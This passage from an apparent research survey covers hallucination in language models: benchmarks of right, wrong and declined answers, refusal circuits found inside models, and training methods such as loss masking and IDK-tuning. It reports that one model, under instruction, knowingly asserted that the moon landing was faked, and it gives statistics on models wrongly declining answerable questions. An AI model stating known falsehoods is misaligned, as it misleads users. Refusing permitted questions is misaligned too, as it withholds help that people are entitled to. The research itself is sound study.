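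Yu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a student to match a separate teacher model. When only one of the two had hints, performance improved early on, but then performance and entropy fell. Giving both the same hints removed the apparent advantage from unequal information, but the student improved less than it did when neither model had hints.

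## What deployed models do when they do not know

Experiments on fine-tuning and self-distillation change one part of training at a time, whereas the chat models people use have gone through many stages of training. These models also sometimes give definite answers without the knowledge to support them. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT named a dissertation from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek named one from Harvard in 2005, and Llama named one from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. None had searched the web.

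### Right, wrong and declined

A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it guesses. OpenAI illustrated this in 2025 by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

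Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that counts wrong answers separately. Models answer hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software without looking anything up. Besides accuracy, the company calculates two measures:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

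At the launch in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, while the leading models of autumn 2026 score above 40. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its older results board, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions. Some of the shares are calculated from the published measures, so they are accurate only to about a percentage point and may not add up exactly.

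| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 8% | 42% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 19% | 18% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The first three models have almost the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gave three times as many wrong answers as Argon. Astra got 13 more questions in every 100 right than Argon and 11 more wrong. If the two models know roughly the same facts, Astra's extra answers were right about half the time, which barely changes the net score. But Astra may also know more, and these totals can't separate a model's knowledge from its willingness to guess.

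A low hallucination rate can mislead too, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the original questions was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's was 15% on the original set and 4% on the revised one, though Google may also have updated the model in between. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) counts accuracy twice as much as avoiding hallucination.

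At the launch, Anthropic led because its models had a low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI did well because theirs were more accurate. By 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a further move in that direction. On the public Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis measured a much lower score of 43 for Fable 5.1, and the safeguards or the test settings may explain the gap. The use of public questions probably explains little of it, because scores on public and private questions differed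 by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models tested on the revised set.

In Anthropic's automated audit, the same model made up the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier messages less often than its predecessors did. A model can therefore become more willing to answer from memory while sticking more closely to its context.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of SimpleQA. That figure alone doesn't show whether the other 29.8% were mostly wrong answers or mostly refusals. On a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared.

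All these tests use difficult questions, and Omniscience is run without web search, so their error rates do not estimate how often people encounter false statements in ordinary use. The tests also do not distinguish mistakes the model would repeat on every attempt from confabulations that would change between attempts.

### Questions with nothing to recall

Omniscience and SimpleQA test recall of recorded facts, but a model that sees only Mrs Hale's record has nothing to recall when asked about her next appointment. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions of this kind, including those that concern the unknown future, rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. In its tests of 20 models, extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced their ability to decline such questions by 24% on average.

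Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, from this and similar evaluations, that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. However, the AbstentionBench figure comes from models of 2025 or earlier and may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training is the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers, and it can change a model's probabilities as well as its wording.

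In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions. The larger pretrained models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. The researchers also trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The models could partly do this for new kinds of question, though their predicted probabilities were less accurate there.

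A model trained further on human feedback was overconfident, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely corrected this. For example, if the scores of two options differ by 5, the model gives the more likely option a probability of 99.3%. Dividing both scores by 2.5 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. The order of the options stays the same, so the correction can work only if post-training mainly exaggerated differences that were already there.

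OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) measured the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. In these multiple-choice tests, confidence means the probability the model assigns to an answer letter, and the model has no option to decline.

Nakkiran and colleagues later found a similar contrast for whole answers. Still, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several common post-training methods make models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. A model can therefore become more truthful on some subjects while its probabilities become a poorer guide to whether it is right.

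Good calibration also doesn't determine when a model declines. Kumaran's four models differed widely in how often they abstained, despite similar accuracy.

### Familiar names and a default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the origin of such refusals. They trained a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made up of features, which are internal signals that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to check whether this had the expected effect.

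The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers found features for "can't answer" that were active by default when a user asked the assistant a question. Jordan's name, unlike Batkin's, activated features associated with familiar names and known answers, which switched the "can't answer" features off. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

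This mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name it recognises, the model named a famous paper by other people. Recognising his name seems to have switched off the default even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a given fact about that person.

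*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported related signals in a pretrained model. Altering them changed whether the chat version of that model declined to answer. Pretraining had therefore produced a signal of familiarity, and fine-tuning apparently connected it to refusals. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model taught to say "I don't know" to some unfamiliar questions also says it to new unfamiliar ones.

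### Components that favour answering or declining

Nguyen and colleagues studied refusals in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used three datasets. One contains questions with no definitive answer, another pairs questions with passages that sometimes lack the answer, and the third has questions that require facts from several documents, one of which may be missing. The last two resemble training texts separated from their supporting information, except that here the information is missing from the prompt.

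Just before a model writes its first token, the researchers compare the scores of two tokens. One is the likeliest token that would begin an answer, and the other is the likeliest that would begin a refusal:

margin = best score for answering − best score for declining

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average area under the curve of 0.81. Even so, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models also declined about 32% of the answerable questions.

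To find out which parts of a model affect the margin, the group put an adjustable gate on the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer. Without changing the model's weights, they adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. In a typical model, about 5% of components had gates that stayed open despite the pressure to close or stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The group calls the components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting" and those whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting".

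Amplifying either group's output up to threefold changed how readily the models answered.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced either wrongful refusals or answers to unanswerable questions, but increased the other. It made the models more or less willing to answer without making them better at deciding when to. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but the models still answered some unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold.

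The push towards answering also came earlier. Even on questions the model correctly declined, it built up over the first 80% of the layers before reversing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer because signals for declining come late and are often too weak to overcome this push.

The components' labels don't fit perfectly. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made models decline less, although the label implies they should decline more. It turned 31.7% of refusals into answers and only 3.4% of answers into refusals. Margins also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, as well as pushing towards an answer.

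The group then trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using only the contributions of the selected components. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network, given the contributions of randomly chosen components, was correct 69.4% of the time. The models evidently contained information about answerability that they didn't fully use.

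The network was trained on labelled examples from these datasets, so some of the improvement may come from learning what their unanswerable questions look like. On two datasets it was not trained on, its advantage over the margins shrank to 6.9 points.

Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy test, which measures how much sampled answers disagree, did little better than chance here, with an average accuracy of about 55%. This doesn't mean that the test fails to detect confabulations, because a model that declines an unanswerable question in every sample is also perfectly consistent. Low disagreement can mean either that the model knows the answer or that it reliably admits it doesn't.

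### Missing signals and the habit of answering

A model may make something up because it has no internal signal that it lacks the answer, or because it has one and answers anyway. The separate network's success points to the second explanation for questions with missing context. The experiment on Michael Batkin is weaker evidence for it, because it shows that a model can make up an answer when researchers override its tendency to decline, but not how often models do so without intervention.

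The error about Karpathy's paper points to the first explanation, since the model's familiarity signal did not flag the particular fact. Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts more such errors, because the model gives some false statements the same confidence as true ones. Nguyen and colleagues' results don't cover these errors, because the study excluded wrong answers to answerable questions.

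Other false statements do not come from ignorance. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed instructions to claim that the moon landing was faked. Anthropic found that the model recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false but made it anyway, partly because it judged that the request would do little harm.

None of this shows how much of deployed models' behaviour comes from training on undetermined targets, because developers don't publish how they handle those targets. Anthropic lists the sources of Mythos 5.1's training data and says it removes duplicates and filters with classifiers, but it doesn't describe what it does with answers that the context doesn't determine or that the model never learned. Argon's greater readiness to decline could come from leaving such targets out of the loss, from examples of admitting ignorance, or from rewards that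 penalise wrong answers. It could also come from a difference in training unrelated to factual questions.

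## Leaving undetermined targets out of the loss

If training on undetermined targets teaches a model to guess, developers could keep the text unchanged and calculate the loss only on the other tokens. Researchers have tried several versions of this, but the trials before 2025 used small summarisation or translation models.

### What masking removes

The ordinary loss on a training example is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Masking multiplies each of these by a number m, which is 1 for a token the model should learn to predict and 0 for a token to leave out:

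masked loss = − sum over t of m_t × log p(y_t | context, earlier tokens)

When y_t, the token at position t, is masked from the loss, it stays in the text, so the model still sees it when predicting the tokens that follow. But the model is not trained to predict y_t itself.

Developers can also delete the sentence that contains the undetermined detail, or drop the whole example. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), Zhou, Neubig and colleagues tried deleting only the unsupported words from translations and got worse results than with masking, probably because this left too many ungrammatical sentences.

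Down-weighting sets m between 0 and 1. On its own, this changes little in the hospital letters example. If every month counts for a tenth as much, the loss is still lowest when the model gives each month a probability of one-twelfth. The model approaches those probabilities more slowly and takes longer to memorise individual appointments.

### Finding unsupported words with a detector

Masking requires a way to decide which tokens to leave out. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a detector on 2,000 news summaries in which people had marked the words the article didn't support. The articles came from XSum, a dataset where most of the journalists' own summaries contain such words. The best version found 83.9% of the unsupported words in a test set, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported.

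They then trained BART, a summarisation model, on 50,000 XSum examples in three ways.

| Training | Words flagged by the detector | Summaries flagged by the detector | Human factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| High-loss examples dropped | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Unsupported words masked | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The same detector chose the mask and scored the results, so the masked model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the detector flags. The human scores are therefore more important evidence. Seven raters judged whether each model's summaries of 50 articles were factual. Masking raised the percentage of "factual" verdicts by nine points, which supports the automatic result, although 50 articles is a small sample.

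Even after masking, most verdicts were unfavourable. All three models started from a version of BART already trained on XSum, so they had probably learned to add details before the experiment began. Masking prevents further training on such details, but it doesn't train a model to stop adding them.

Zhou and colleagues tested masking on translation from Chinese to English. They had only 870 translated sentences from patents, so they used a first model to translate a much larger collection of patent sentences and trained a second model on the results. Their detector flagged 10.0% of the words in the second model's translations as having no basis in the Chinese text. Dropping whole sentences with a high loss reduced this to 8.3%, and masking individual words reduced it to 6.4%. Masking also slightly improved the translations, as measured by their overlap with reference translations. The first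 model's errors usually affected only part of a sentence, and masking let the second model learn from the rest.

### Using the loss to find them

A detector needs labelled examples, real or artificial. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed using the model's own loss instead. They read 300 newspaper headlines from a summarisation dataset and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would receive. One headline said that Microsoft would release its software on "Thursday", but the text didn't mention a day. The average loss was 34.3 on the headlines with missing facts and 20.5 on the others.

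Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the examples for a while, so that its losses become informative.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that separates the worst share c of examples from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip every example above that threshold.

They justify this with a bound on total variation distance (TV), which measures how easily an ideal classifier could tell the model's text from human text. It runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (always):

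TV² ≤ ½ × KL divergence between the remaining data and the model + 2c + c²

Suppose a model fits 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. Its cross-entropy loss on the full data is infinite, but with c = 0.1 the bound still guarantees a TV of at most 0.46. But in their main experiment, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6. The last two terms of the bound then add up to 1.56, so the bound guarantees nothing, because TV can't exceed 1.

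Crowd workers gave headlines from the model trained with loss truncation an average factual accuracy rating of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 3.63 for the human headlines. This version also generated several candidates and chose among those to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the rating doesn't show how much loss truncation contributed.

An example's total loss is a crude guide to whether its target contains an unsupported detail, because most of the tokens have nothing to do with that detail. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, note that a 20-word XSum summary may contain three or four wrong words. They trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then trained it for another 5,000 while leaving the highest-loss tokens, roughly half of the total, out of the loss. Summaries became more factual, according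 to Goyal and Durrett's detector, without copying more from the article. Dropping whole summaries with a high loss gave no improvement over ordinary training.

Flores and Cohan found that in XSum the loss was no higher on unsupported details than on supported ones, so it could not identify the unsupported ones. On five datasets they compared loss truncation with a version that also drops whole examples but ranks them only by the loss on names, dates and numbers. They also tried deleting sentences or examples that contained unsupported details. For three of these datasets, the table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one unsupported detail. ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summaries.

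| Training | Cochrane | Cochrane ROUGE | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 69.3% | 44.7 | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% | 37.6 | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Finer loss truncation | 20.6% | 21.8 | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Unsupported sentences deleted | 42.1% | 33.7 | 32.0% | 70.0% |
| Unsupported examples deleted | 37.1% | 31.9 | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The finer version halved the rate on Cochrane's medical summaries, but ROUGE fell from 37.6 to 21.8. Some of that fall is harmless, since a summary that leaves out an invented date overlaps less with a reference that has a date. But the summaries also got worse. For the review of fluid infusions during labour, this model gave no date but wrote about "transabdominal amniotics", which is not a treatment.

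Deleting sentences worked best on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries have several sentences. It kept more than 99% of the examples and raised ROUGE from 29.9 to 34.5. In XSum every summary is one sentence, so deleting the sentence removes the example. Both kinds of deletion discarded about 46% of the XSum training data, and the gain was small. On Cochrane, deleting examples left only 245 of 3,568.

Loss-based selection would also stop working on the hospital letters if training continued long enough. A month that the model can't predict has a loss of 2.48 nats, well above that of a drug name it can copy from the record. Once the model has memorised the appointments, their loss is close to zero, so the rule keeps them in training. Developers would have to choose the mask before then.

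### The slot, the clause and the letter

Suppose the hospital masks only the month. The model still learns to end every letter with "Follow-up in", after which it must write something. The letters no longer influence which month it chooses, so its choice depends on what it learned about such sentences in pretraining. Any way of choosing a month is still right for one patient in twelve, so masking the month doesn't change the share of wrong appointments.

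Masking does help in one way, by keeping the model from memorising the months over repeated passes and becoming nearly certain of them. The month it gives is then more likely to vary between samples, so comparing several answers is more likely to show that it is guessing.

To stop the model from naming a month, training has to change the word it writes just before the month. Suppose again that the clerk writes "Follow-up month not recorded" for the 30% of patients whose entry in the appointment book is blank, and that the record doesn't show which patients these are. After "Follow-up", the model chooses between "in" and "month". If the developers mask both "in" and the name of the month, only the letters for patients with blank entries still train this choice, so the model learns to write "month not recorded" every time.

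| Left out of training | New letters that name a month | New letters that say "month not recorded" | Training letters that still teach drug names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | All |
| The month, masked | 70% | 30% | All |
| "in" and the month, masked | Almost none | Almost all | All |
| The sentence naming a month, deleted | Almost none | 30% | All |
| Every letter naming a month | Almost none | Almost all | 30% |

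These figures assume that the model has learned the probabilities well and samples from them. Masking the clause is the best of these options if the hospital wants to keep the rest of each letter and have the model mention that the month is missing. The phrase would be wrong for patients who have an appointment, but it wouldn't send anyone to the hospital in the wrong month.

Masking the clause works only because some letters have something other than a month after "Follow-up". If every letter named a month, the model would get no training on what to write after that word, and would do what it had learned in pretraining. Deleting the sentence would still work, because the model would learn to end the letter where the sentence had been.

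The usual ways of choosing a mask miss the word "in". A detector is unlikely to flag it because it isn't a factual claim. A rule based on loss may also mask part of the honest phrase. With the 70:30 split, "in" has a loss of 0.36 nats, "month" in the honest phrase has 1.20, and the name of the month has 2.48. A rule that masks everything above 1 nat would remove the names and the start of the honest phrase but keep "in", so the model would learn to name a month in every letter.

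Goyal and colleagues give an example of a partly masked clause. A BBC summary says that a rugby player called Jack Lam has signed a new two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". The article contains neither his first name nor the date. Their rule masked "Jack", "two", "until" and "2018", but kept "year", which is easy to predict after "two". The model was still learning to continue a claim about the contract's length, even though the article didn't support the number. The rule did catch "until", which commits the sentence to giving a date.

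Details that depend on a masked word cause a similar problem. In the example where a January appointment always goes with an abnormal biopsy, the biopsy sentence has almost no loss once "January" is in the context. A loss-based rule would therefore mask the month and keep the biopsy sentence. A detector that checks each claim against the patient's record could mask both.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) applies masking to preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. It labels whole sentences as factual or not, and suggests that labeling clauses and phrases would work better. Finer labels would keep more correct text in the loss, but for the letters they would help only if they also covered the words leading up to the unsupported detail.

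### Tests on newer models

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of masking doubtful facts in a modern chat model. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on real users' requests, with responses written by DeepSeek-V3. Software split the responses into individual facts and scored how well each was supported. The masking-only version left every fact with less than a perfect score out of the loss. It averaged 73.84 on three factual tests, compared with 74.01 for ordinary fine-tuning, so masking made no clear difference.

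This is weak evidence against masking. The scores measured whether a fact was well supported, not whether the Qwen model already knew it, and the tests largely measured how well the model used information it was given. Two of the tests used trivia questions, but the researchers supplied five relevant passages with each question, so a model could score well on them and still invent answers when it had no passages.

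The full PRISM method adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) on doubtful tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the target. This penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so it mainly affects targets the model is confident about. Unlike masking, it pushes the target's probability down. The average factual score was 0.5 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest model, and 2.8 and 1.4 points higher for two models with 8 billion weights each.

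Xu and colleagues also tested a filter called NOVA, which comes closer to selecting examples by whether the model has already learned their content. It samples ten responses to each request and favours training examples whose response agrees with the model's most common answer. It also scores the quality of the examples, so its effects can't be attributed to familiarity alone. The average factual score rose from 74.0 to 74.4 for the smallest model and from 73.0 to 74.9 for the larger Qwen model, but fell from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1.

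In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used masking while teaching models to check their own answers. Each training example contains a question, the model's first answer, a related question to test that answer, a reply to the related question, and a second attempt at the original question. These are followed by a judgement of whether the two attempts agree, and then a final answer or a refusal. Many of the first answers are wrong, and training on them could teach the model the errors it is supposed to catch.

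The researchers therefore compared training on everything, masking only the wrong answers, and masking everything up to and including the last wrong answer. The table gives averages calculated from their results for eight models on trivia questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| Self-checking, nothing masked | 59.4% | 10.2% | 30.4% |
| Self-checking, wrong answers masked | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
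| Self-checking, everything up to the last wrong answer masked | 63.0% | 12.4% | 24.6% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the self-checking examples, with or without masking. Masking only the wrong answers mostly made the models more willing to answer. It raised the number of right answers in all eight models, but also raised the number of wrong ones in five. In Gemma 3 4B, right answers rose from 44.1% to 52.5% and wrong ones from 6.7% to 14.1%. On average, about two-thirds of the extra answers were right. Altinisik and colleagues consider this a better balance, which is reasonable if a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm.

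None of these experiments masks exactly the answers the model doesn't know and keeps the rest of each response in the loss. Becker and colleagues came close, but they rewrote the responses, sometimes as refusals, so masking alone might not make a model decline as often as theirs did.

### Facts the model should have learned

A simple rule would be to mask every detail that the context doesn't determine. In the letters, this would mask the months, but also "Canberra", because the patient's record contains nothing about Australia. That may not matter much in fine-tuning, since masking the capital in a few letters doesn't make a model forget it if it has already learned it. In pretraining, the context is only the earlier part of the same document, which doesn't determine most facts when they first appear. The rule would mask them there, and the model would have to guess at facts it could have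 memorised.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used software to find facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and insert a database query before each one. A sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, would contain a query for his date of birth, followed by the date from the database. They left the returned value out of the loss but kept the query and the rest of the sentence in it, so the model could learn when to query the database and how to use the result, with less pressure to memorise it.

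They compared a 382-million-parameter model with an ordinary model trained on the same articles. One test measured the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supported. In the other, the models completed short factual statements.

| Model | Supported claims in biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Returned facts masked, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
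| Returned facts masked, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With the database off, the masked model completed 13.5 percentage points fewer statements than the ordinary one. Masking may not explain the whole gap, because the model had also learned to rely on the database. Without it, the model still wrote biographies in which about 87% of the claims were unsupported, so masking the facts had not made it cautious.

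The same approach suits training agents, which are models that use software tools. Suppose a training transcript contains a query to the hospital's appointment system, the reply "March", and a letter that ends "Follow-up in March". The model can't predict the reply, and it doesn't need to, because the system will supply it in real use. Developers can mask the reply and train on everything else. The context now determines the month in the letter, since the model can copy it from the reply. This avoids the problem with masking only the slot, as long as the system returns a reply.

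Developers need a rule that keeps facts the model should memorise, such as Canberra, in the loss but leaves out the month of Mrs Hale's appointment. Zhao and colleagues cite the earlier method Rho-1 as evidence that pretraining works better when it concentrates on informative tokens. One way to find such tokens would be to compare the model's loss with a larger model's, much as Ahdritz and colleagues did to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the model being trained gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 and the larger one gives it 0.95. Their losses are 3.00 and 0.05 nats, and the large gap shows that the smaller model has something to learn. For the month, both models have a loss of 2.48 nats, so the gap is zero and the rule masks that token.

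This rule would also mask rare facts that the larger model never learned, even if the smaller one could have memorised them. Masking facts that appear only once in the training data has a similar drawback, because Feldman's calculation implies that some of them will be needed later. If developers are concerned that new facts will damage old ones during fine-tuning, they may not have to leave the new facts out, since Kaplan and colleagues limited that damage with self-distillation.

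## Replacing unknown answers with an admission of ignorance

Masking removes an unknown answer from the loss but doesn't teach the model what to write in its place. Developers can instead make "I don't know" the target. They then need a way to tell which answers the model doesn't know, and that method largely determines which guesses the model stops making.

### IDK-tuning

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token meaning "I don't know" (IDK) to a model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Their method, IDK-tuning, needs no labelled questions. When the model's most probable token isn't the one in the text, part of the target moves to the IDK token:

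λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the true token ÷ highest probability of any token)

new target = (1 − λ) on the true token + λ on the IDK token

They call λ the uncertainty factor. The ½ is a setting that leaves the true token at least half of the target. When the true token is already the most probable, λ is zero, and the model trains on ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for false alarms:

penalty = −log(1 − probability of the IDK token)

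Suppose the text reads "Australia's capital is Canberra", and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.4, Canberra 0.1 and the IDK token 0.01. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.1/0.4), or 0.375. The target becomes 62.5% Canberra and 37.5% IDK, and the loss is 0.625 × 2.30 + 0.375 × 4.61, or 3.17 nats. Training pushes Canberra's score up by 0.525, instead of 0.9 under the ordinary loss, and the IDK token's score up by 0.365. If Canberra had been the model's most probable answer, λ would be zero and the penalty would push the IDK token's score down.

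The IDK token can become the most probable reply to a new question even though the true token keeps at least half of every target. This can happen because the true tokens differ across the many questions that the model can't answer, while the rest of the target always goes to the same IDK token.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, precision (the share of its answers that were right) rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, while recall (the share of all questions it answered correctly) fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. The table converts these figures and those for TriviaQA into shares of all questions. The two alternatives leave the model unchanged. One discards answers with a low token probability, and the other discards answers that vary too much between samples.

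| Method | PopQA: right / wrong / declined | TriviaQA: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36% / 65% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
| Probability threshold | 21% / 11% / 68% | 41% / 17% / 42% |
| Agreement between samples | 20% / 9% / 70% | 53% / 24% / 23% |
| IDK-tuning | 21% / 6% / 74% | 52% / 20% / 28% |

For every 100 questions on PopQA, the model gave 15 fewer right answers and 59 fewer wrong ones. On TriviaQA it gave 28 fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. Training on the same text with the ordinary loss hardly changed the original scores, so the extra text can't explain the improvement.

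The method failed on the two smallest models tested, which had 70 and 160 million weights, and their recall collapsed. They initially gave the new IDK token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the resulting updates enormous. Their predictions spread out towards a uniform distribution, and at the worst point the larger of the two predicted no tokens correctly. Both recovered only partly. Larger models trained without the cap and the false-alarm penalty also failed, because they learned to predict the IDK token almost everywhere.

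### The case the uncertainty factor misses

The uncertainty factor compares the probability of the true token with that of the model's top prediction, rather than measuring how uncertain the model is. Suppose a model has learned the hospital letters well and gives each month a probability of one-twelfth. The true month's probability then always equals the highest one, so λ = ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. The loss treats the month as a correct prediction and even penalises the IDK token. IDK-tuning therefore misses the case where the context gives no information about the target and a calibrated model can only guess.

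A real model's probabilities would be slightly uneven, but this would have little effect on λ. If March has probability 0.10 and each other month has 0.082, λ is about 0.09 for a letter that names another month. If March has 0.90, λ is about 0.49. The value is largest when the model gives a wrong answer a much higher probability than the correct one, which may be common for trivia questions.

The method can also shift probability to the IDK token when the model is unsure only about wording, not about a fact. If a model gives "mom" a probability of 0.6 and "mother" 0.3, and the next word in the text is "mother", the method moves a quarter of the target probability to the IDK token. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the method only to tokens such as names.

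*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in fine-tuning, so its method, selective abstention learning, has the same blind spot. In the main version, the model never outputs the new token. Instead, the software generates several candidate answers and marks down those in which the token had a high probability at many steps. Llama-3-8B answered 33.2% of PopQA correctly before any fine-tuning, 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions that included unfamiliar ones, and 39.0% with selective abstention learning.

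They also tried letting the model output the token. When it does, the software discards the answer and has the model write a refusal. On 500 PopQA questions, the token was among the three most probable next tokens for 77.8% of the questions the model didn't know, and its probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the questions it did know.

### Relabelling the answers a model gets wrong

A more direct approach is to test the model on the fine-tuning questions first. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked a pretrained model each question once and compared its answer with the correct one. The main version kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model was therefore still trained to state answers it didn't know, but with a warning. A variant replaced those answers with an expression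 of uncertainty, and later studies often call this variant R-Tuning.

LLaMA-7B refused 96.6% of a set of questions with false premises after R-Tuning, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. These questions have no right answer, and *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes them from questions that have an answer the model happens not to know. A model could learn to recognise a nonsensical question without learning to recognise when it doesn't know an answer.

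Testing each question once produces some wrong labels, because a model may guess correctly by luck, or know the answer but give it in the wrong format. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were little better than chance for questions close to the classifier's dividing line, so the researchers fine-tuned only on the quarter of questions farthest from it. They used "I don't know" as the target wherever the classifier predicted a wrong answer.

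Their score combines how well a model answers known questions correctly and how well it declines unknown ones. The method's gains over R-Tuning are modest. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1 with this method and 74.4 with R-Tuning. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions nearest the line instead of the farthest quarter, its score fell from 77.6 to 73.2, which supports their view that ambiguous examples do harm.

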